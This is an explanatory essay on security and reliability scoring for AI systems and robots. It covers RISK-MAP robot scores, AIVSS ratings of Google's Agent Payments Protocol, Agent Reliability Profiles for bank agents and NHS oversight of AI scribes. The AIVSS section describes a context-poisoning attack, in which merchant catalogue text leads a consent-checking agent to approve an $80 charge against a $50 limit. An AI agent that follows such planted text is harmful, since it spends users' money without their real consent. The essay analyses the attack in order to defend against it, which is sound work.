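Surve and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on uncertain inputs by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. They varied the inputs by up to 25% in each of 1,000 runs. The resulting margins were 3.2 percentage points for Digit, 4.1 for the G1 EDU and 2.8 for Pepper. Narrow margins are to be expected because random errors in hundreds of inputs largely cancel out. However, the simulation cannot reveal errors that push many inputs in the same direction, because it only varies inputs around their original values. If datasheets tend to exaggerate how well makers have implemented their defences, for example, all three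 scores are too high. The simulation also cannot account for attacks missing from the list.

The robots also differ too much for a simple ranking. A less capable robot may score higher because it lacks the parts that attackers would target, and RISK-MAP does not correct for this. Surve and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for diagnosing individual robots and finding patterns across the industry, although they also promote it for cross-platform benchmarking in their abstract.

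### What 79.5% means for a bystander

Digit's score of 79.5% means that, by the assessors' estimates, its documented defences cover about four-fifths of the listed attacks, weighted by severity. The score does not measure a bystander's chance of injury. Injury affects the calculation only as a possible result of a successful attack.

Even there, the score cannot measure how dangerous the robot is overall, because severity appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the final formula. If two robots have the same defences but every attack on the heavier one has twice the impact, its severity weights all double, the factor of two cancels, and both robots get the same score.

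A robot safety assessment starts with the people near the machine. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in Part 1 and the finished installation in Part 2. It fits Digit's warehouse work better than Pepper's job of talking to visitors, but it is a useful comparison for both. Four of its concerns have only a loose counterpart or none in the RISK-MAP list.

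| Concern | What the safety assessor needs to know | Nearest entry in RISK-MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Force and pressure on a person's body when the robot touches them | None |
| Speed | Whether the robot keeps within its speed limit during the task | Tampering with control settings |
| Stopping | Time and distance the robot needs to stop with its actual load | Delaying the control loop |
| Human presence | Whether sensors detect a person early enough | Hiding a person from the sensors |

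A hypothetical warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.1 seconds to react to a person, then 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half-second, the robot travels 0.3 metres (0.1 while reacting and 0.2 while braking), and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The sensor therefore has to detect the person from at least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement error. If a shelf blocks the sensor's view until the gap is 0.9 metres, the robot can hit the person even if its software has no weaknesses and nobody has tampered with it.

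Walking robots are even harder to stop safely. Cutting the power usually makes an industrial arm bolted to the floor safer, but it may make a two-legged robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

The security assessment still contains information that a safety engineer would want. One of the two weaknesses it lists for Digit is interference with the timing of the robot's computations. In an experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, such interference made another humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, fall by disrupting its balance control. A safety engineer could use that finding, but not the 79.5% figure, to investigate whether Digit might fall in the same way and whether ordinary software could cause the same delay without an attacker.

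### Scoring an agent that spends money

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the base score combines eleven ratings of how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much an exploit would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings may not distinguish well between attacks on language models. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 such attacks and found little variation in the scores.

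One weakness in their evidence is that three language models produced the ratings, which the researchers then averaged and reviewed. Averaging may have removed some of the variation. As a check, the researchers had the models rate nine known software flaws, and the CVSS ratings exactly matched the published ones for seven of them. But the models may have seen those published ratings in training, whereas the 56 attacks had no published ratings.

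The Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds ratings designed for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) used AIVSS version 0.5 to assess the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for letting agents shop and pay. Under the protocol, a digitally signed mandate proves what the user authorised. The paper identified 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol, and eight of the threats scored "High" in at least one deployment.

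One of the eight, pre-signing context poisoning, involves misleading the agent before anyone signs. In the demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The merchant states in its catalogue that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A consent-checking agent, whose instructions have become too lenient, accepts the explanation, and the user approves the higher limit. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid because the deception happened before the signing.

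The formula for the score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) / 2 × ThM × MF, rounded to one decimal place

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM is a multiplier for threat maturity, which depends on whether attackers already use the technique or researchers have only demonstrated it. MF is a multiplier for mitigation that falls below 1 when defences reduce the exposure.

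Context poisoning has a CVSS base score of 8.3. An attacker can exploit it over a network without special privileges, and it does serious damage to the integrity of the transaction. The ten agentic ratings are:

| Factor | Rating |
|---|---|
| Autonomy of action | 0.5 |
| Tool use | 0.5 |
| Memory use | 0.5 |
| Dynamic identity | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | 1 |
| Self-modification | 0 |
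| Goal-driven planning | 1 |
| Contextual awareness | 1 |
| Opacity | 1 |

These add up to 6.5, and averaging that with 8.3 gives 7.4. Aviv and colleagues set ThM to 0.97 for a demonstrated attack and MF to 1 because they assumed no mitigation. The result, 7.178, rounds to 7.2 and falls in the High band, which starts at 7.0. If the assessor had lowered one rating by half a point, the result would have been 6.9, or Medium.

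Averaging often lowers the base score, although the agentic part is supposed to amplify it. Here the score fell from 8.3 to 7.2. Replaying a signed mandate has a higher base score, 8.9, but an agentic score of only 4.0 when a single agent is involved, so its final score is 6.3. If several agents can reuse the mandate at once, the agentic score rises to 5.0 and the final score to 6.7. A conventional flaw with the worst possible base score of 10 and no agentic features could never score above 5.0, so a security team that ranked all its work by AIVSS might leave it until last.

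Different assessors seem to reach similar results. Eight independent experts each rated 15 threats, and their ratings fell in the same severity band as the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but showing that threats in the High band cause more harm than those in the Medium band would require data on losses.

### The missing terms

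A safety risk estimate needs to include how often people are exposed to a hazard, how likely exposure is to harm them, and how severe the harm would be. Suppose people walk close to the warehouse robot 200 times a day on 250 days a year, or 50,000 times a year. If the robot fails to stop in time on one approach in 100,000, it will hit someone about once every two years. If one collision in ten breaks a bone, there will be about one fracture every twenty years. Managers can compare that figure with the level of risk they tolerate.

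AIVSS contains none of these terms. An agent's score does not depend on how many people use it or how many decisions it makes each day. Threat maturity is the closest term to a likelihood, but it describes the state of attack techniques, not how often a user will suffer harm. The impact ratings in the CVSS base score cover information and services. CVSS 4.0 has optional ratings for human safety, but AIVSS uses only the base score, which excludes them.

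Khlaaf's objection to using vulnerability scores for safety questions, described earlier, also applies to AIVSS. An attacker who corrupts agents' instructions might make one agent overpay for a camera and another order ten times the correct dose of a drug. If the two agents had the same access and design, both attacks could have the same CVSS and agentic ratings, and so the same AIVSS score.

RISK-MAP comes closer because it includes both a likelihood and an impact on people. But the likelihood is that of an attack, and the final percentage doesn't reflect total severity because the calculation divides by it. RISK-MAP also has no term for exposure, so the same robot could get the same score in an empty warehouse and a crowded station.

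### A verified evaluator and five unverified systems

Both scoring systems rely on an assessor's judgement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method intended to confine that judgement to a few visible steps. An assessor looks in named files for evidence of each security control, such as a limit on requests, and rates the control from 0 to 3. A program applies fixed rules to score the feasibility of each attack technique, also from 0 to 3. The techniques come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If a core defence against a technique is missing altogether, the technique's feasibility score is 3.

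Huang and colleagues then proved four properties of the program:

- Every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3.
- Every possible set of control ratings produces a result.
- The program applies the rules in the stated order of priority.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible.

The check used a solver, which is software that searches for an input that would break a rule. It ran 302 searches and found no such input. This is a stronger result than testing would give, because even the 15 controls in the trials have over a billion possible combinations of ratings.

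The proof covers only the program. An evaluator that gave every system the worst rating would also stay on the scale, always produce a result and never give a system a worse rating for improving. Something close to this happened when Huang and colleagues tried a stricter policy, under which no control could substitute for another. All five projects in the trial received the worst possible total, both before and after a set of hypothetical improvements.

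Much less is known about the projects themselves, open-source AI programs that include KServe and vLLM, two tools for running models. The assessors rated only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, those for which they could expect evidence in a public code repository. They scored missing evidence as 0, so a team that practises its incident response but keeps the records private gets the same rating as one that never practises. Huang and colleagues also gave every attack the same impact score, 2 out of 3, because they could not see where people used the software.

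The ratings also depended on the assessor. When a second person independently rated two of the projects, the two assessors agreed exactly on 60% of the ratings and differed by at most one level on 96.7%. The exception was KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor rated 0 and the other 2, and verifying the program that processes the ratings does not show which one is right.

Real repairs did change the framework's ratings. Huang and colleagues added an inventory of software components and an automated code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, and in each case the feasibility rating of one of 54 attack techniques fell by one level. They did not test the lower ratings by attacking the copies. They say their results are not a forecast of incidents or a claim of compliance with any certification scheme.

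### What scores are useful for

Huang and colleagues designed their framework to support audits, compare projects and track changes over time. A safety case is poorly suited to these uses because it covers only one system in one setting. If two robots each have a sound safety case, a buyer still can't tell from them which robot has fewer weaknesses, and an engineer can't tell from either one what to repair first.

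Scores can help engineers decide which repairs to make first. Suppose one attack on a robot has a severity of 0.6, and a repair would raise its coverage from 80% to 95%. Another has a severity of 0.3, and a repair would raise its coverage from 20% to 80%. Multiplying severity by the gain in coverage gives 0.09 for the first repair and 0.18 for the second. If both cost the same, the engineer should start with the second, even though it addresses the less severe attack. The numbers are rough, but anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to challenge. Aviv and colleagues similarly used their scores to choose which of the 48 threats to demonstrate.

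Comparison works best when the list of attacks stays the same and the systems have similar functions, as when a maker scores the same robot before and after an update. The scores can rank only repairs that counter an attack on the list. Better brakes would leave the warehouse robot's security score unchanged, so a manager who ranked repairs by that score alone would never buy them. Yet if the robot could brake in 0.2 seconds, it would need a gap of about 0.7 metres and would stop before reaching the person who appears at 0.9 metres.

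## Reliability profiles for AI agents in banks

The Agent Reliability Profile is a proposed document in which a bank sets out what one of its AI agents may do and its evidence that the agent keeps to those limits. It gives no overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal in a working draft circulated for comment in September 2026. Michael Hsu formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, as Acting Comptroller. He now co-chairs a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The group includes several banks, according to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body of financial authorities.

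Banks already use agents for consequential work. At DBS, a bank in Singapore, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. But each bank describes its agents in its own terms, so outsiders cannot easily compare agents from different banks. Hsu and colleagues want a common form for these descriptions. They define reliability narrowly, as performance and containment under stated conditions over a stated period.

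### Why the Profile covers a deployment

An Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployment at a given time, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings, operating environment and accountable owner. It is narrower than a protection profile under the Common Criteria, which describes a class of products.

A bank's own configuration determines much of the risk. A vendor might sell the same loan agent to two banks, one of which lets it read test data while the other lets it write to the live lending system. Evidence from the vendor that the agent reads payslips accurately would be useful to both banks, but it wouldn't show whether the second bank's agent can overwrite a customer's record. Hsu and colleagues therefore accept a vendor's assessment as evidence within a Profile, but not as a substitute for one.

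The same reasoning applies when agents work together. One agent might retrieve account data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. Together they can move money, which none of them could do alone, so the bank has to profile and test the whole chain.

### The scope and the issued Profile

For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is:

S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

- T is the autonomy tier. At T0 the agent takes no actions, and at T1 a person starts each one. At T2 the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it needs to. At T4 it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits.
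- O is the operational design domain, the term in driving automation for an operating context. It includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- A+ and A− are the sets of permitted and prohibited actions. The draft has twelve classes of action, running roughly from harmless to hard to undo: A1 is reading data, A9 is moving funds and A12 is creating other agents or delegating to them.
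- C is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent. The bank chooses them from a catalogue of 55.

The issued Profile adds four elements:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence and the source of each item. F is the floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions, and their status. V sets how long the Profile is valid and which changes end that validity. I identifies the issuer, deployment, method and form version, and includes the signatures.

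Hsu and colleagues mention a loan-origination agent as an example of tier T2. It pulls an applicant's credit record, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. They do not work out a Profile for the agent, so the table gives one for an invented bank.

| Element | Entry for the loan agent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| T | T2: a loan officer approves each write | Draft |
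| O | Refinancing of homes in Ohio, up to $400,000, from payslips and tax returns | Invented |
| A+ | A1 read; A2 compute; A3 draft; A4 only to pass doubtful cases to an officer; A5 only to fill in draft applications | Classes from draft, selection invented |
| A− | Recommending approval or refusal; A6 to A12, including contacting applicants and moving funds | Classes from draft, selection invented |
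| C | Approval step; credentials that can write only to draft applications; log of every tool call | Controls adapted from draft, selection invented |
| E | 2,000 test runs; 6,000 logged approvals; 50 planted errors, of which officers caught 46 | Invented |
| F | No attempted prohibited action; no made-up income figure; stops in at least 98% of cases outside O. All passed | Adapted from draft's other examples, 98% invented |
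| V | 1 to 31 October 2026, or until a listed change | One-month period from draft's other examples, dates invented |
| I | Signed by the head of mortgage lending; form version 1.0 | Invented |

Each entry in the scope can be false. The entry for O is false if the agent continues with an application from Indiana. The entry for A− is false if the agent's credentials would let it e-mail applicants, even if it never has. The entry for C is false if the approval step appears in the bank's policy but not in the running software.

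The tier is the hardest entry to check because it depends on how people behave. If the officers approve everything within three seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, regardless of the software settings. They look at how long approvals take and how often officers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest planting harmless errors, which software would block before they take effect, to see whether officers notice. They have not yet set thresholds for these measures. A new agent has no approval log, so at first the bank can only infer the tier from the settings.

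The boundaries between action classes are also unclear. In the United States, a lender's full credit check leaves a mark on the applicant's file and can slightly lower their score, even though pulling a credit record looks like A1, which Hsu and colleagues describe as having no side effects. They expect such boundary cases to take up committee time.

### Three levels, a benchmark flag and the floors

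The form of the Profile stays the same at every level, and only the evidence behind it changes.

At Level 1, the Asserted Profile, software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent, but the profile can still expose a conflict, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the credential allows writing. Level 1 is meant to be cheap enough that a bank can use it to list all its agents.

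At Level 2, the Validated Profile, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. The tests include routine work, cases outside the domain, failed tools, delayed responses from staff and documents with hidden instructions. The bank may then claim that it found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested.

At Level 3, the Verified Profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests and signs a separate report. Hsu and colleagues cite the evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria as a precedent, but moving up those levels mainly makes an examination more thorough, while moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who does the testing.

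A bank can reach different levels for different parts of the scope, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

L(headline) = min{L(T), L(O), L(A), L(C)}

If an assessor has verified the loan agent's permitted actions but the bank has only asserted its controls, the headline is Level 1.

The benchmark flag requires an independent assessor to run the agent in a shared reference environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time. This lets buyers compare agents from different banks. However, the reference environment lacks each bank's own systems and permissions, so a good benchmark result does not raise the Profile's level.

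Floors prevent the averaging problem seen in the robot scores, where a good total could hide one undefended attack. If the loan agent attempts one prohibited action during testing, the bank cannot issue the Profile, however well the agent did everything else. At Level 1, though, a floor that depends on the agent's behaviour has not been tested.

Finding no failures in 2,000 runs does not rule out a low failure rate, as with the 1,000 questions put to the document assistant. The draft lists how often to repeat a test among its open research questions.

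Many of the recommended measures come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes twelve, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In its evaluation of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model will make its loan agent more reliable.

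### What voids a Profile

The claim stops holding whenever the agent operates outside S(D). Certain changes also normally void the Profile itself:

- a new operating domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- a new way for agents to delegate to each other
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour

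The fictional bank would need a new Profile if it extended the service to Indiana or let the agent e-mail applicants about missing documents. Smaller changes require only partial retesting, and cosmetic changes require none. Hsu and colleagues have not settled how to distinguish these kinds of change. They also acknowledge that an agent can drift between checks, so some risk remains even while a Profile is current.

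Reissuing Profiles often would be impractical for a bank like BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. The draft therefore includes a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do and which each agent's own Profile refers to. This saves work but concentrates risk. If a faulty template gave 3,000 agents write access above the ceiling, the bank would lose the platform's Profile and the 3,000 agent Profiles that refer to it.

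### The Profile beside a safety case

The Profile includes several parts of a safety case, some in more detail than usual, but it lacks the parts that deal most directly with harm.

| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the Profile |
|---|---|
| Scope | S(D) and a statement of what is excluded |
| Main claim | The agent functions reliably within its boundary, not that it is acceptably safe |
| Evidence | E, with the source of each item |
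| Hazard analysis | No method; some useful ingredients |
| Argument from evidence to claim | A test plan drawn from the scope; no written argument |
| Case that residual risk is tolerable | None; a field records risks that the bank has accepted |
| Expiry | V, with dates and a list of changes |

Hsu and colleagues provide some ingredients of a hazard analysis, including the cost of failure, a grading of actions by how easily someone can undo them, and "hazard triggers" that make a T3 agent ask for help. But they give no procedure for finding hazards. A safety analyst would ask what happens if the loan agent confuses two applicants with the same name. A tester working from the four axes might also think of this, but the method does not ensure it.

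The following numbers, also invented, illustrate the missing argument about residual risk. Ten of the 2,000 test runs contained a misread income figure. At the same rate, 2,000 applications a month would produce ten errors a month. Officers caught 92% of the planted errors, so if they do equally well with real ones, they will miss about 0.8 errors a month, or about ten a year. If one in ten of these leads a family to take on a mortgage it cannot afford, about one family a year will suffer serious financial harm.

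In a safety case, the bank would have to either reduce this or argue that it is tolerable. It would also have to defend the assumption that officers catch real errors as often as planted ones, which Hsu and colleagues list as an open question. The bank can issue the Profile without doing this calculation, because the misread figures don't breach any of the Profile's floors. Hsu and colleagues leave it to the bank's managers and board to decide how much risk to accept.

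In its letter, MLCommons contrasts scoped claims with a "single, unbounded claim" that a system is safe. A proper safety case is also bounded, and the Profile could supply much of the evidence for one.

### What the Profile leaves out

Hsu and colleagues exclude fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and cybersecurity adequacy from the Profile. Suppose a loan agent misreads foreign tax documents more often than American ones and passes the affected applications to an officer as doubtful, so immigrants wait weeks longer for a loan. The Profile can remain valid because every action is permitted and an officer approves every write, even though the bank may be breaking discrimination law.

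The draft covers only some security risks. Testers try hostile inputs and hidden instructions, because these can push an agent past its limits, but the draft expressly excludes data theft through cyber vulnerabilities. Every statement in the Profile could therefore still be true after a thief had copied every applicant's tax return.

Hsu and colleagues want the Profile to supplement rather than replace existing frameworks, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Those frameworks concern how an organisation manages AI in general, and the Profile would add evidence about individual agents. Hsu and colleagues also admit that banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They would therefore treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled, though they say that only pilots can show whether this is enough.

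The draft reports no pilot, and there appears to be no published criticism of it so far. Its five-phase plan begins by testing whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If Level 1 Profiles prove expensive or don't help anyone make decisions, the work can stop after the second phase. The draft's statement that Verified Profiles are "tractable today" looks optimistic, because the plan leaves the question of who qualifies as an independent assessor to the fourth phase.

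### The gap in US bank guidance

Hsu and colleagues justify the Profile partly by pointing to a gap in American bank supervision. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, such as the statistical formulas that banks use to score borrowers. The Federal Reserve issued its version as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

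In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. The guidance still covers other AI models. If the loan agent consulted a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance would apply to that model but not to the agent.

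Hsu and colleagues say the exclusion created a "vacuum" in supervisory expectations. This is fair in the sense that banks lack a common reference for agents, but the exclusion did not free them from a binding rule, because the Federal Reserve letter contains no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the letter, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

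The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, after the draft appeared, by announcing a framework for its examiners. The bulletin is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US government's new term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to issue a framework specifically for AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may consider how much autonomy a system has, what it has permission to do and whether anyone can reverse its actions. These factors closely resemble the Profile's axes.

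The two documents also share some concerns. The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if the system changes, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), citing a law firm's analysis, reports that the OCC also warns that a person who only clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. An examiner visiting the invented bank could therefore ask for the loan officers' approval log even if the bank had never compiled a Profile.

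## AI note-taking software in English hospitals

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Some scribes also draft letters or suggest the standard codes that hospitals use for diagnoses. The clinician should check each draft before saving it. About 40% of British GPs say they have used a scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

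NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is the main national document for hospitals that want to use AI scribes. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025 and the current, third version on 29 July 2026. It wants hospitals to write a safety case, check the supplier's documents, assess the risks to personal data, train staff and monitor the notes once the scribe is in use. A single deployment therefore needs safety cases, a security assessment and certificates.

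### Four requirements

| Requirement | Who produces it | Who signs or checks it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 safety case | Supplier | Supplier's clinical safety officer | Risks to patients from the product as designed |
| DCB0160 safety case | Hospital | Hospital's clinical safety officer | Risks to patients from using the product in that hospital |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | Supplier | Hospital's officers for each subject | Clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability |
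| Medical device registration | Manufacturer | Manufacturer for the lowest class, an independent approved body for higher ones | Only scribes with a medical purpose |

DCB0129 and DCB0160 are NHS England's standards for clinical risk in health IT. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that under both, a clinical safety officer runs or oversees the safety work, which can include workshops to find hazards and a review of the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. A supplier that has already written a risk file for medical device regulators still needs a DCB0129 case. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, DCB0129 covers only risks to patients and has its own NHS procedures, while ISO 14971, the international device standard, also covers risks to users and the environment.

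The two standards have less legal force than many hospitals may think. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This means a hospital has to consider them and should have a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since strengthened the duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises the standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which identified important gaps, including AI governance. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

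The DTAC is a form that suppliers fill in for buyers. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* introduces a version with 25% fewer questions, which fully replaced the old one on 6 April 2026. The technical security evidence includes penetration testing, in which testers attack the product to find ways in. On the hospital's side, NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* lists an accountable officer and suitable experts for each subject. For interoperability, the officer could be the chief information officer, and the experts could include a technical architect. NHS England also expects the hospital and the supplier to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security measures.

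Because the DTAC form also covers the supplier's compliance with DCB0129, a buyer may receive the safety and security evidence together and treat "passed DTAC" as one result. The form can also go out of date quickly. Concentric Health, which sells consent software to hospitals, releases changes continuously and says in its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* that its answers apply to the latest version of the product. This saves paperwork, but a penetration test, like the Windows 2000 evaluation, examines one particular version, and somebody has to decide when a change is large enough to repeat the test.

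### When a scribe is a medical device

When NHS England first invited suppliers to join a national registry of AI scribes, it required them to register their products as class I medical devices, the lowest risk class. That changed on 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Five of its nine examples are not medical devices, including scribes that only transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a discharge letter, or suggest codes for conditions that somebody named aloud. The other four are medical devices, including a scribe that suggests diagnoses and an agent that orders tests without asking a clinician.

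The MHRA decides whether note-taking software is a medical device by its intended purpose, which it judges from the instructions, labels and advertising. Two of its examples are scribes with identical functions that summarise consultations. One manufacturer claims nothing more than that, but the other advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", so only the second scribe is a medical device. A disclaimer does not exempt a scribe if its manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere.

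The Royal College of Physicians objected to this approach. Its statement, *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, argues that a scribe makes judgements about relevance when it decides what to include in a summary, and that these judgements can influence treatment. The college also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. The MHRA would reply that a clinician reviews the summary and relies on their own knowledge. That reply works well for a wrong word, which the clinician can see in the note, but less well for an omission, which they can notice only by remembering what the patient said.

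Dropping registration removes less scrutiny than it may seem to. Only devices in class IIa and above need certification by an approved body, so class I registration never meant that an outsider had checked how often a scribe leaves something out. But the manufacturer of a registered device has a legal duty to monitor it after sale. If a scribe is unregistered, the hospital has to get similar monitoring through its contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, tells boards that their contracts should let them audit the supplier and address new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

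NHS England's guidance does not fully match the MHRA's new position. NHS England revised the regulatory sections in version 3 to agree with the MHRA, but a box in the appendix still describes AI summarisation as "high functionality" that "likely would qualify as a medical device". Hospitals should follow the MHRA on this point because it is the regulator, although it warns that its guidance is not a definitive statement of the law. DCB0129 applies whether or not the software is a medical device, because NHS safety requirements cover all digital products.

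### An omitted allergy

In this invented example, a patient at a skin clinic mentions in passing that her throat swelled up the last time she took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Her record does not list the allergy. The AI scribe drafts a clear account of her rash but leaves out the remark about amoxicillin, and the doctor signs the note. Four months later, another doctor sees no allergy in the record and prescribes amoxicillin for a chest infection.

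A hazard log is the working list of everything that could harm a patient, with the controls for each item. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets terms for suppliers, requires a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, so that the hospital can make its own assessment. The allergy would appear in both logs:

| Entry | Supplier's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
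|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft note omits an allergy the patient mentioned | Patient's record lacks an allergy she mentioned in clinic |
| Causes | Model treats the remark as small talk; microphone misses it | The same, and the doctor signs without checking |
| Controls | An allergy box that the doctor must confirm | Doctor asks about allergies directly; pharmacist checks prescriptions |
| Evidence | Doctors in a trial caught 80% of omissions | Doctors in the hospital's own clinics caught 40% |
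| Monitoring | Error reports from all customers | Regular comparison of recordings with notes |

Say the hospital uses the scribe in 100,000 consultations a year. In one consultation in 50, the patient mentions an allergy missing from the record, and the scribe omits one in 40 of these. If one uncorrected omission in ten leads to a prescription for the wrong drug, and doctors catch a fraction c of the omissions, the number of patients affected each year is:

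100,000 × 1/50 × 1/40 × (1 − c) × 1/10 = 5(1 − c)

With the supplier's figure for c, one patient a year receives a drug to which she is allergic. With the hospital's figure, three do.

The supplier cannot measure c for the hospital. Doctors in a trial know they are being studied, and they may have time to read each draft while they still remember the conversation. In a busy clinic, doctors may sign twenty notes together at the end of the afternoon. They may also come to trust the scribe after a few hundred good drafts, a habit known as automation bias, which NHS England lists as a risk. The omission rate can differ too. NHS England warns that the position of the microphone matters and that scribes may do worse with some regional accents, speech disorders and people who speak English as a second language. A hospital with many such patients could have a higher omission rate than the supplier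 found, even with the same software.

For these reasons a hospital needs its own safety case. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* lets a hospital create one by adding local hazards to the supplier's case. The hospital's clinical safety officer approves the result before anyone uses the software with patients, and the hospital reviews it every year. The danger is that a hospital signs a template without replacing the supplier's assumptions. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes, but was still developing them when it issued version 3.

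The choice of control can affect a scribe's legal status. A reminder that the allergy box is empty would probably leave the scribe outside medical device regulation, because the MHRA allows checks for "potentially missing data". If the scribe also recommended a different antibiotic, it would be a device. A supplier would still have to word the reminder carefully, because NHS England wants suppliers to limit the risk that users ask an unregistered scribe to identify missing parts of a consultation.

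### Why a clean penetration test doesn't help here

Imagine that the supplier changes one instruction to the model, asking for notes half as long. The model now omits three allergies in 40 instead of one. The logins, encryption and network connections are the same as before, so a competent team of testers would get the same result from both versions:

P(clean test | one omission in 40) = P(clean test | three omissions in 40)

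A clean security test is equally likely whether the software omits a lot or a little from its notes, so it gives the hospital no reason to revise its estimate of omissions. The test is useful evidence about whether strangers can get at the recordings, and the hospital should cite it for that, but not beside the allergy entry in the hazard log.

A general security score would not help either, because nobody attacked the scribe in the skin clinic.

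### A security weakness that changes the record

NHS England treats integration between the note-taking software and the hospital's electronic record as essential. Staff who copy and paste notes by hand can put one in the wrong patient's file, and integration removes that step. It also gives the software permission to write to the record. Khozam's opinion article *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* calls for "least-privilege access" for such tools, meaning each one gets only the permissions it needs.

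Suppose the hospital's testers find that the scribe's account can edit any patient's allergy list, although it only needs to add draft notes. Anyone who stole the account's password could delete allergy records across the hospital. The supplier's penetration test might not have found this, because the hospital set the permissions when it installed the scribe.

For the security team, this is a data integrity weakness. The clinical safety officer should add it to the hazard log as a new cause of an existing hazard, a missing allergy in a patient's record. The existing controls don't work against it, because the doctor checks the note before saving it and the thief changes the record afterwards. The pharmacist relies on the same allergy list, so sees nothing wrong.

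Like the typing-error rate in the drug-pump example, the estimate of three patients a year covers only accidents. If a thief deleted the allergy records of 2,000 patients in one night, and one in ten of those patients later received a drug they were allergic to, there would be 200 wrong prescriptions unless someone noticed the deletions first.

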